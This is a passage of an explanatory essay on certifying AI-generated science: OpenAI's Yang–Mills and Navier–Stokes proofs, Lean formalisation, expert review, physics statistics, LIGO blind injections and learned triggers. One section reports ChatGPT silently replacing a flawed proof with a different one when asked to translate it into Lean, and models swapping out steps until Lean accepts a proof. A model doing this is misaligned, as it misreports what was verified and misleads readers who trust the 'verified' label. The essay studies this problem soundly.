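On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central part of modern physics, exists as a piece of mathematics. The proof came with Lean code, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would a few weeks later. But the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short and had been in a public library long before anyone had a proof. For Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI itself proposed the formal theorem, and five physicists then had to decide whether it meant what OpenAI had announced.

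### What it means for the theory to exist

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to 4 gravitons' physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), electromagnetism uses the simplest version and the two nuclear forces use more complicated ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is partly about whether the quantum theory makes mathematical sense.

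Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem, start from electromagnetism and replace its group of symmetries with a larger one. The symmetries of electromagnetism are like turns of a dial, whose order makes no difference. In the larger group the order matters, as it does when you rotate a book about two different axes. As a result, the particles that carry the force act on each other, as gluons do in the strong nuclear force, whereas photons mostly pass through one another.

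Physicists have used these theories for decades, with approximations and simulations that agree well with experiment. Mathematicians have a stricter standard, under which a quantum field theory exists if somebody can construct an object that satisfies a list of axioms. For example, the laws must look the same to every steadily moving observer, nothing may influence anything else faster than light, and there must be a state of lowest energy.

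A common strategy is to define the theory on a grid of points and then shrink the spacing towards zero. The hard part is to show that the answers approach finite values, as the sum for the zeta function does at s = 2. Mathematical physicists had already done this for simpler theories. OpenAI's result covers ordinary spacetime, with three dimensions of space and one of time. It concerns the "pure" theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter such as quarks.

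The result leaves open the other half of the prize problem, the mass gap. A theory has a mass gap if every state except the vacuum has at least some fixed positive amount of energy, so the theory contains no massless particles. The question of mass is as old as Yang–Mills theory. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts a 2019 interview in which Yang, then 96, recalled that the theory seemed to require a charged particle with no mass, which does not exist in nature. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful. Simulations indicate that the interactions between gluons produce a mass gap, but nobody has proved it.

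### Why the first formal theorem was too weak

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the three results it announced that day. According to DoNews, the shepherds were to understand and verify the proofs, explain them readably, trace the earlier work they used and decide how to release the material.

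For Yang–Mills, OpenAI approached David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances. Gross brought in Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. 4 gravitons interprets the choice of Gross as an attempt to win approval from a leading figure in the field, since he is not known for this kind of mathematics. Jaffe is known for it, and he co-wrote the official description of the problem, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether a theorem answered it. Douglas had followed the problem for twenty years.

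Boyle also chose his own witnesses, which gave his readers some reason to discount their testimony. The committee deserves more trust than those witnesses because it reported faults in the work OpenAI had sent it.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) issued their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, on 3 November. They said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They attached a list of rules and procedures and promised a full day's notice before releasing any material.

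The formal theorem OpenAI first offered had a valid proof, but Douglas and colleagues report in their fourth statement, of 25 November, that the theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory.

A theory can satisfy the axioms of quantum field theory without being Yang–Mills theory. Even a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy them. Similarly, a proof that some smooth function equals zero at every whole number could be describing a sine wave or the function that is zero everywhere. To identify a theory as Yang–Mills, a theorem has to include a condition that rules out the others.

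For this reason, Jaffe and Witten ask for more than the axioms. The theory must have quantities corresponding to those in Yang and Mills's equations. Gross helped discover that the force weakens at short distances, and the quantities must behave there as physicists calculate from this weakening. A theory of particles that never interact would fail that test because it has no force to weaken.

The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. So the fault was in the theorem that OpenAI had proposed as the test, not in the construction. The fourth statement does not describe the committee's tests, although an obvious one would be to compare the theory's short-distance behaviour with the textbook calculation. This omission weakens the certificate, because a reader who learns that the first test was inadequate has good reason to ask what the later ones were.

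Other famous problems will raise the same difficulty. On Xena, Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. The statement needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, which is a lot to read even without a proof.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of it. Missing credit is unfair to the people who did the work, and it also makes it harder for specialists to see which parts of the argument they already know and which are new and need the most attention.

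### The dispute over withholding the proof

The committee kept the proof private while it worked. In its first statement, which Gross's institute published as KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, it said it thought it had a responsibility to check such an important claim before distributing it. Many mathematicians were unhappy about the wait. Lausson (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, that the committee hoped to publish the Lean code the following week, but that the 1,147-page written proof would come later. The committee announced the release on 9 November. The files went up on GitHub the next day with a part still missing, according to Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

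Douglas and colleagues defend the delay by pointing out that they found the theorem too weak and the credit incomplete. They therefore think a group like theirs should hold material for a short, fixed period and release it with an account of what it establishes. They compare this with the preprint server arXiv, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days, and argue that their questions were harder and needed more time. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not just OpenAI.

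Their findings show that the proof needed examining, but not that the examination had to be private. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of strangers compiled it within a day. More readers might have spotted the weak theorem sooner, and some might have recognised their own uncredited work. OpenAI had already announced the result, so the hold couldn't stop people from hearing the claim before its limits, and it left the public without the evidence for two weeks.

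The mathematician Ethan Sussman and Alpöge had also been using AI on the same problem and had posted their unfinished work online. OpenAI's rough timeline puts its result before that posting, as 4 gravitons notes. While the proof was private, nobody outside OpenAI could compare the two approaches.

On 25 November the committee accepted that the group applying a hold policy should not also set it, though it still thought a brief hold was valuable. It called for an open discussion among physicists, preferably run by a professional society, and said it would not delay any releases in the meantime. It published everything it still had from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

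OpenAI's October announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the theory of gluons, and completions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The committee's approval of the pure theory does not extend to these. The committee has also received several submissions from other people working on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. They are free to publish whenever they like, and the committee has not promised to review every submission.

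The complaint about closed doors resembles Hobbes's objection that the master of the place decided who could watch Boyle's experiments. The committee's concession partly answers that objection, although no professional society has yet taken over the job.

### The open examination of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The shepherds advised OpenAI to release its three October results in three different ways. The experts organised an open examination of one of the other results, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a widely used assumption in computer science.

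The hypothesis concerns puzzles with yes-or-no variables, where each condition involves three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, perhaps 1.3ⁿ, but the number still grows exponentially. The hypothesis says that, for some number c above 1, no method can solve every puzzle in fewer than cⁿ steps. To refute it, somebody has to show that for every c above 1, however close to 1, some method can.

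Computer scientists agree on what all these terms mean, so an outsider could start looking for mistakes in the argument right away. With Yang–Mills theory, people first needed a specialist to judge what would count as success. That is a good reason to consult a committee, but outsiders can still read the proof while the committee deliberates.

### Navier–Stokes: when the paper and the code differ

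OpenAI had already run into a different mismatch with its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced on 8 September. That dispute was over whether the code that Lean had checked matched the proof people could read.

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 AI agents found such a breakdown. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the agents ran for 88 hours, and translating the argument into Lean and verifying it took another 17. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives it. The official problem allows such a force in two of its four versions. OpenAI settled both, though it said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Navier–Stokes proof that Alpöge helped produce in November needs no outside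 force.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written paper with its Lean code. It begins with a much simpler example, in which a student tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the student factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate the student's proof into Lean, it wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw "verified in Lean" beside the student's work would trust a false argument.

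The model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. If a step in the written argument is wrong, or just awkward to formalise, the model can replace it, and Lean cannot compare the formal proof with the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's code and paper differ. In the first, the paper bounds one function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The code proves a weaker estimate, which uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

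The paper's version still seems right, and you can check the main step by hand. That step breaks the function into waves. With four extra derivatives, a wave of frequency k contributes at most a constant multiple of 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute at most about 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, as the estimate requires. The code takes a slightly less efficient route but still proves the theorem.

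The second difference is larger. To show that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds the effect of the difference between their pressures, using a published result about certain operators. The Lean code instead uses an easier result and different inequalities. Its bound also depends on how sharply the velocities vary, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They dispute that Lean checked the paper. A mathematician who uses one of the paper's estimates in another problem may therefore be relying on something that nobody has verified. Unchecked arguments do sometimes fail. Buzzard notes on Xena that a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers that came without Lean code.

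Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare one paper with its code, as the three of them did for two estimates, but the work is slow. The Yang–Mills committee set out to make the same kind of comparison for a written proof of 1,147 pages.

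### Who had the idea first

The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the two of them had used a specific method to solve a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations, Scientific American reports. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* cites OpenAI's explanation that it was seeing good results on an easier problem, and mentions an estimate that the company spent more than $10 million on the effort. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

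OpenAI had not published its proof when it first described the result to the press. By then, Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted preprints on related problems, with Lean code that anyone could check. The preprints and code help establish what the pair had done by that point, but they cannot show where OpenAI's idea came from. Settling that would require dated records of the prompts, the model's runs and what the people directing it knew.

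Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider worry of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work. If researchers decide they can't, the people best able to check these results will have a reason to avoid the tools. Authorship is also unsettled. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

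### A formula physicists could check by hand

Some AI results in physics need much less machinery. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, a Harvard theorist who had been unimpressed by ChatGPT, agreed to try it after a former student joined OpenAI. Strominger, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and their colleagues were studying how gluons scatter off each other.

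Physicists calculate the odds of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. For one family of gluon collisions, the standard argument gave an amplitude of zero. The team found that the argument fails for special arrangements of the particles, and worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expressions quickly became unwieldy. GPT-5.2 simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

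OpenAI said that another version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem and produced a "formal proof". Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, on a Lean discussion forum, that the company had not explained what kind of proof it was or what language it used. For this result the omission did little harm, because physicists had other ways to check the formula. A standard recursion builds the amplitude for many gluons out of the amplitudes for fewer, and they could test whether the formula satisfied it. They could also test whether the amplitude reduced to a simpler one in the known way as the energy of one gluon shrank to zero. Neither check requires knowing how the model guessed the pattern.

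### When the experts' answers were wrong

All of these checks rely on experts, who make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research problems from physicists who had worked out the answers but never published them. Each would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, the solver must calculate a timescale in a model of a four-dimensional black hole by finding a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapting its equations and solving them numerically. Two of the weaker AI models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

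GPT-6 Astra, working without hints and with access to the web, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that its score was initially nearly 90 per cent, and that the researchers then showed the model the human solutions and asked it where it had gone wrong. Its output instead identified mistakes in the human solutions. The experts found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them, after which their answers agreed with Astra's. Going by those two scores, about four or five of the 50 expert answers were wrong.

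Other tests have had worse problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on the theory of solids and liquids. It also audited a larger set of 230 physics questions and rejected 98. It traced 86 of those rejections to the question or its reference answer, and eight to the model.

A referee who had compared Astra's answers with the experts' would therefore have rejected several correct results. When a referee's answer differs from a model's, it makes sense to find the step where the two calculations diverge or to have a third person do the calculation separately, though either is more work than most referees now do.

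Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The experts rechecked the answers that Astra disputed, so a mistake they shared with the model could have gone unnoticed. Some of them had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, from a single run of each model, so a model could have reached a correct number through an unsound derivation.

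Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin admitted to Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his. He now sends Astra one of his old papers every day, through a free subscription from OpenAI, and says it produces comments on nearly all of them. Somebody still has to work out which comments point to real errors.

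## Particle physics and gravitational waves: sealed data and planted signals

Experimental physicists have relied on trained classifiers for decades, mostly without trying to interpret them. These programs take the measurements from one particle collision and score how closely it resembles the kind the physicists are looking for. Nobody can follow how a large network arrives at a score, but physicists can measure how often ordinary collisions get a high score by accident, and for most purposes that is enough. It is harder for them to avoid adjusting the analysis, perhaps without noticing, until it gives the result they were hoping for.

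### Fixing the analysis before opening the box

Their main safeguard is blind analysis, in which they settle every step before looking at the data that could contain the signal. A search for a new particle usually goes like this:

1. Physicists simulate collisions that produce the particle and collisions that don't, and train the classifier to tell them apart.
2. They choose the score a collision needs to pass, then freeze both the classifier and the threshold. The real collisions in the signal region, where the particle would show up, stay hidden.
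3. They measure how much background, meaning ordinary collisions, gets through. For this they use control samples, which are real data that should contain almost no signal, such as collisions whose measured mass is a little too high or too low.
4. They estimate the systematic errors, which more data would not average away. If the detector's energy readings could be off by 1 per cent, they shift the readings by that much and see how far the predicted background moves.
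5. They unseal the signal region, or "open the box", and count.

Suppose physicists predict 100 background collisions and count 150. Random counts around 100 typically vary by about 10, the square root of 100, so the excess of 50 is five times the typical variation. If the prediction could also be off by 10, the combined uncertainty is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the excess is only about 3.5 times that uncertainty.

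A poor classifier makes the search less sensitive because it throws away signal or lets in background, but it doesn't produce a false discovery as long as the control samples reveal how much background it lets in. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026), a classifier adds no selection bias if physicists train it for a specific signal and fix it before they examine the data. If they train it on the same data they are about to test, it can pick out a chance cluster of collisions, which will look significant because the classifier selected it.

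Physicists also have good reason to distrust their own reading of a graph. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones based on a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

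### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when an excess in their data reaches five sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of a random variation. If there is no new effect, chance produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. The probability that the discovery is wrong is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand.

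The rule goes back to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to know why so many newly claimed particles had failed to reappear. He estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 graph features a year that somebody might take for a particle. At that rate, chance alone would produce plenty of impressive bumps:

| Size of bump | Chance at any one place | False alarms among 100,000 a year |
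|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | About 135 a year |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | About 3 a year |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | One every 35 years |

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and they can now correct for it within a single search. They generate about a hundred fake data sets that contain only background and scan each one as they would the real data. They count how often the evidence for a signal rises past a low threshold, then use a formula to estimate from that count how often much higher peaks would occur. In one published example, the search range contained about 5.6 effectively separate places to look. For a five-sigma bump, the formula multiplies the probability that background alone would produce a bump at least that strong by roughly 1 + 5.6 × 1.25 × 5, or 36, which lowers the significance to about 4.3 sigma. The factor is larger than 5.6 because physicists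 can also move the supposed signal to the best position within each place.

When physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, the ATLAS experiment had an excess of 5.9 sigma at one mass. Correcting for the wide range of masses it had searched multiplied the probability of such an excess arising by chance by about 100, which left 5.1 sigma. Nobody formally corrects for all the other searches at the same laboratory. Grosso and colleagues think the five-sigma margin should cover those, and that physicists should therefore apply it after correcting for the range covered by the search itself.

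The margin also protects against underestimated systematic errors. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) points out that a three-sigma effect may not be real if the true uncertainty is several times larger than the estimate. Even a result that is very unlikely to be a chance fluctuation could come from a faulty detector. Louis Lyons argued in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) that a single rule is too blunt, because searches differ in how many places they cover, how plausible the effect is and how well people understand the errors.

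### A neutrino map that depends on neural networks

IceCube is a neutrino detector at the South Pole, with 5,160 light sensors frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but occasionally one hits an atom in the ice and produces a flash of light. In *Observation of high-energy neutrinos from the Galactic plane* (2023), the IceCube Collaboration reported neutrinos from the disc of the Milky Way, which earlier searches had failed to find.

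Neural networks helped IceCube select 59,592 events from ten years of data, whereas an older method had selected 1,980 from seven years. For every neutrino IceCube records from space, it also records about 100 million muons, particles created when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. The first networks discard most of this background, taking about a millisecond per event. Slower networks and a set of decision trees then sort what is left. Another network predicts how much light each sensor should register for a neutrino of a given energy and direction, and a conventional fitting procedure finds the direction that best matches the light recorded. The typical uncertainty is about 7 degrees, or 14 times the width of the full moon.

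Even after this sorting, only about 7 per cent of the events came from space. Most of the others were neutrinos made in the atmosphere, and the researchers could not tell which were which. They could only test whether slightly more events than expected came from the direction of the Milky Way.

To find out what to expect by chance, the researchers scrambled the data by replacing each event's right ascension, the sky's equivalent of longitude, with a random value and leaving everything else unchanged. IceCube sits at the South Pole and turns with the Earth, so over time it observes all longitudes in a given band of sky almost equally. Scrambling therefore smears out any pattern fixed to the stars but preserves the effects of the ice, the sensors and the networks. Muons that a network wrongly accepted, for example, would appear in both the real and scrambled maps. The researchers made many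 scrambled maps and checked how often one matched the Milky Way as well as the real map did.

They had chosen their tests before seeing the directions. Three predicted patterns of emission gave 4.71, 4.37 and 3.96 sigma. Because they had tried three patterns, they tripled the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the best one. This raised it from about 1.3 to 3.8 in a million and lowered the significance to 4.48 sigma, which is short of five sigma. The best fit attributed 748 events to the Milky Way. They called the result an "observation" in the title but "strong evidence" in the text.

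The scrambling test gives good grounds for believing that the excess is real, even if nobody understands the networks. It is less helpful for interpreting the excess. The best-fitting pattern was about five times brighter than its model had predicted, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether the excess came from a diffuse glow or many faint sources. They also needed simulations of how many real neutrinos the networks would miss to convert the number of events into a brightness.

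### The Big Dog

LIGO, an American observatory for gravitational waves, had to be ready to make a discovery from a single event. These waves stretch and squeeze space very slightly, and LIGO looks for them with laser beams in two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. A real wave should reach the two detectors no more than about a hundredth of a second apart.

The collaboration's scientists also knew that they might fool themselves. LIGO's 2007 slides, *Blind Injection*, proposed secretly adding false signals to test whether the searches could find them and to practise making a discovery. Before the 2010 observations, LIGO and its European partner Virgo authorised about five people to do this. Everyone else knew only that the data might contain false signals.

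On 16 September 2010 an alert woke Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, at 2:40 in the morning. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, he and Alan Weinstein describe a loud signal with the rising "chirp" that physicists expected from two black holes spiralling into each other. Nine people discussed it by phone for half an hour, then used robotic telescopes to look for a flash of light. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog.

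To estimate how often noise could produce such a match, the analysts used a method similar to IceCube's scrambling. They shifted one detector's record by several seconds, so that any matching signals had to be accidental. A hundred such shifts produced nothing as loud (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*). They then tried shifts of every multiple of five seconds on four months of data, which simulated 200,000 years of observation, and found five matches at least as loud. This gave a rate of one in 40,000 years, or one in about 7,000 years after a correction for six kinds of search. The chance of such a false alarm during the observing run was about 7 in 100,000, or roughly 3.8 sigma.

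All five accidental matches paired the Big Dog's signal in one detector with noise in the other. With those few seconds of data removed, no accidental match was as loud as the Big Dog. But the analysts knew which seconds to remove only because they had already seen the candidate, so removing them would have broken the blinding. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says there is no right answer and suggests calculating the background both ways.

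After six months of work on what turned out to be a fake signal, more than 300 LIGO scientists met in Arcadia, California, with about another hundred online. They had written a paper and, after arguing over every word of its title, called it "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves". An independent committee had checked the work and, according to LIGO's own account, the vote that it was good enough to announce was unanimous. The scientists had already opened the champagne when Jay Marx, the laboratory's director, opened an envelope and told them that the signal was fake.

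The software had found the signal, but the details it recovered did not match those in the envelope. The planted event was a black hole merging with a neutron star, in another part of the sky. Within hours the scientists traced the difference to two mistakes by the people who had planted the signal. They had used an outdated model of it, and a sign error at one detector had shifted the source's apparent position. Once the analysts allowed for both mistakes, they recovered the right answers. A planted signal can ease the experimenter's regress because somebody knows what a working instrument should find.

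The exercise also tested people's judgement. Kanner and Weinstein write that some colleagues were tempted to explain the event away and others to play up anything in its favour. Knowing that the event might be fake gave both groups a reason to doubt themselves. The exercise also forced several hundred people to agree on how much evidence they needed while no real discovery was at stake.

It could not show whether they would reject an unfamiliar fault that looked like a gravitational wave. In 2003 a strictly blind search had flagged an event that turned out to be noise from a propeller plane over the Washington site. Weinstein explains that nobody had prepared a rule for excluding planes because private planes are not allowed to fly there, but the pilot was lost. Microphones had recorded the plane, yet the scientists argued at length over whether they could discard the event after seeing it.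 Weinstein concedes that a purist would not call LIGO's searches blind, because its scientists keep discovering new ways the detectors can go wrong.

When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the collaboration reused its 2010 checklist. No team was planting signals then, but the scientists searched dozens of data channels for traces of a fake, including one that a disgruntled former colleague might have planted. Some wanted to wait for a second event before announcing anything. A probable one came in October and a clear one in December, and the collaboration announced the detection in February 2016.

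### One collider, two detectors

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on its ring, so that each can check the other's results. Building a second collider to do this isn't feasible. Each detector has its own magnets, sensors, analysis software and thousands of scientists. In 2012 both found the Higgs boson at about the same mass, with a significance of 5.9 sigma at ATLAS and 5.0 sigma at CMS, both before correction.

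Agreement between ATLAS and CMS is weaker evidence when both signals are small. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) reports that both detectors saw an excess of pairs of photons at around 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs. The excess had a significance of 3.9 sigma in ATLAS and 3.4 in CMS, but it disappeared with more data. According to *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (2026), no departure from the Standard Model at the LHC has yet passed five sigma.

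IceCube has no twin experiment of this kind, so it varies the method instead. Its follow-up, *Analysis of the Diffuse Astrophysical Flux from the Galactic Plane* (2025), combines the roundish flashes of the 2023 study with two kinds of long tracks, using 12.1 years of data. The tracks come from different events than the flashes and need different selections, but all three samples rely on the same model of the ice, so a mistake in it could affect them all.

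ATLAS and CMS share a collider and also use many of the same programs to simulate collisions and predict how particles move through matter. If those programs describe sprays of particles wrongly, both teams will train their classifiers on the same mistake. Control samples should expose much of it, but physicists often need simulation again to carry a measurement from the control region to the signal region. The two teams' background estimates could therefore be wrong in the same direction, so the detectors, like Boyle's witnesses, are independent only where they don't share a source of error.

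### Searching for anything unusual

Physicists can depend less on simulation by training models on real collisions. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes five such methods, one of which also uses simulated examples. Three of the five train a classifier to distinguish collisions in a narrow range of masses from a sample that represents ordinary background. A new particle in that range would give the classifier a real difference to find, but without one it has only noise to work with.

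CMS kept the 1 per cent of collisions that each method scored as most unusual and looked for a bump in the distribution of their masses. The largest excess was 2.9 sigma, too small to count as a discovery. To test whether the methods could detect a signal, the researchers added artificial signals to simulated data and repeated the whole analysis, including the training. All five methods did better than a search that ignored the internal structure of the particle sprays, but worse than a search designed for the specific signal.

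They also tested one approach on a known particle, the top quark, without telling the classifier which collisions contained it. The classifier detected it at more than ten sigma. They then scrambled one input at a time to see which affected the score most. The most important inputs showed that the unusual sprays had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and split into three prongs, all known properties of the top quark. People could therefore work out what the classifier had found without reading its weights.

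These methods reintroduce the bias that a classifier fixed in advance avoids. The most thorough correction is to retrain the classifier on many fake data sets that contain only background, but this takes a great deal of computing. Training on one part of the data and testing on another takes less. Grosso and colleagues recommend using anomaly searches to find leads, which physicists should then follow up with a specific hypothesis and fresh data.

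### Triggers that decide what to keep

All of these checks need stored data. The LHC produces up to 40 million beam crossings a second at each large detector, far too many to store. In CMS, a first stage of fast electronics called the trigger keeps 100,000 of them a second and permanently discards the rest. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that this stage rejects 99.75 per cent of crossings, deciding on each within 3.8 microseconds.

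Traditional triggers keep events with features that physicists have listed in advance, such as a very energetic muon. CMS has added two learned triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to catch events that nobody thought to list. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress an event into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. Because these networks train on a random sample of real events, they rebuild common types well and unusual ones badly. In 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events, according to Vami. As a check, physicists looked at muon pairs in the events AXOL1TL kept, and well-known particles such as the Z boson stood out clearly.

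So far, the learned triggers have worked alongside the traditional ones, and they mostly keep events that CMS would otherwise lose. The risk will grow if physicists give them more of the limited storage. A random sample of rejected events can show whether a trigger is discarding a common kind of event. But if a new particle appears in only a hundred events, a sample of one in a million will almost certainly miss it.

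CMS has also changed what counts as unusual. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) reports that AXOL1TL's fifth version, introduced in 2025, scores an event by how badly the network rebuilds it, while earlier versions based the score on the compressed numbers. Anyone who later finds a strange cluster will need to know which version selected each event. Keeping track of this will become harder if triggers adjust themselves in real time, which *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) explores.

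ATLAS introduced its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, for 2026, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). That gives physicists a second chance to catch an unexpected event. But ATLAS's approach also relies on autoencoders, so both experiments might discard the same kind of collision, and neither would have a record of it.

### Detectors that a program designed

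In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 gravitational-wave detector designs found by a search program. The program starts with a general layout of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. It repeatedly adjusts their settings, simulates how well the result would detect waves, and keeps changes that help. In simulation, the designs outperform the best human plans for future detectors, but physicists do not yet understand why some of them work.

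This is a fairly mild form of opacity. Each design is made of familiar components, and established physics describes how they affect light. A sceptic can run the same layout in a different simulator and compare the results. However, a simulation includes only the noise its developers thought of, and LIGO's history suggests they will miss some. It would be sensible to test a small prototype before paying for a detector several kilometres long.

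Krenn is more worried about solutions that nobody can understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he expects them in physics fairly soon and calls the prospect a "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He hopes other tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Even a detector that nobody understands could be useful, since engineers can build it and see whether it works.

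### Theories beyond any test

A theory of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, may not offer even that. Physicists expect its distinctive effects to become strong at energies about a thousand trillion times higher than the LHC's. No collider that anyone knows how to build could reach those energies.

In 2016 Abedi, Dykaar and Afshordi searched LIGO's data for faint echoes after a black-hole merger, which might be indirect evidence of quantum structure at a black hole's edge. They reported tentative evidence at 2.9 sigma. Weinstein objects that they estimated the background from only 32 seconds of data, and that LIGO's noise is full of similar ringing. LIGO itself needed about ten days of data to support a five-sigma claim.

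A proof checker can't settle the question either. If an AI system proposed a theory of quantum gravity, Lean could confirm that the theory's predictions follow from its axioms, but not that the axioms are true of nature. Kagan-Kans notes that experiment ties physics, unlike mathematics, to the real world, and that the most open questions in physics are so open that it's unclear how quickly AI can help. Physicists could still require a theory to be consistent and to reproduce Einstein's equations at large scales. But two theories could pass both tests and disagree about what happens inside a black hole, and physicists would have no grounds for certifying either as true.

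## New materials from a robot laboratory

Chemists can make a new material and measure it, so certifying one should be easier than certifying a theory of quantum gravity. They still have to identify the powder they made from indirect evidence, usually X-rays, and then find out whether anyone has made it before. Software can now propose materials, and robots can mix them, far faster than people can identify the results or check whether they are new.

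The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the test case. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Other chemists soon argued that none of the 41 was new.

### From a database to a furnace

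The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals whose energies researchers have calculated from quantum mechanics. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has less energy. The team allowed a margin of 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. They took compounds missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of crystals people have made, and dropped any that contained toxic, radioactive or very rare elements or would react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

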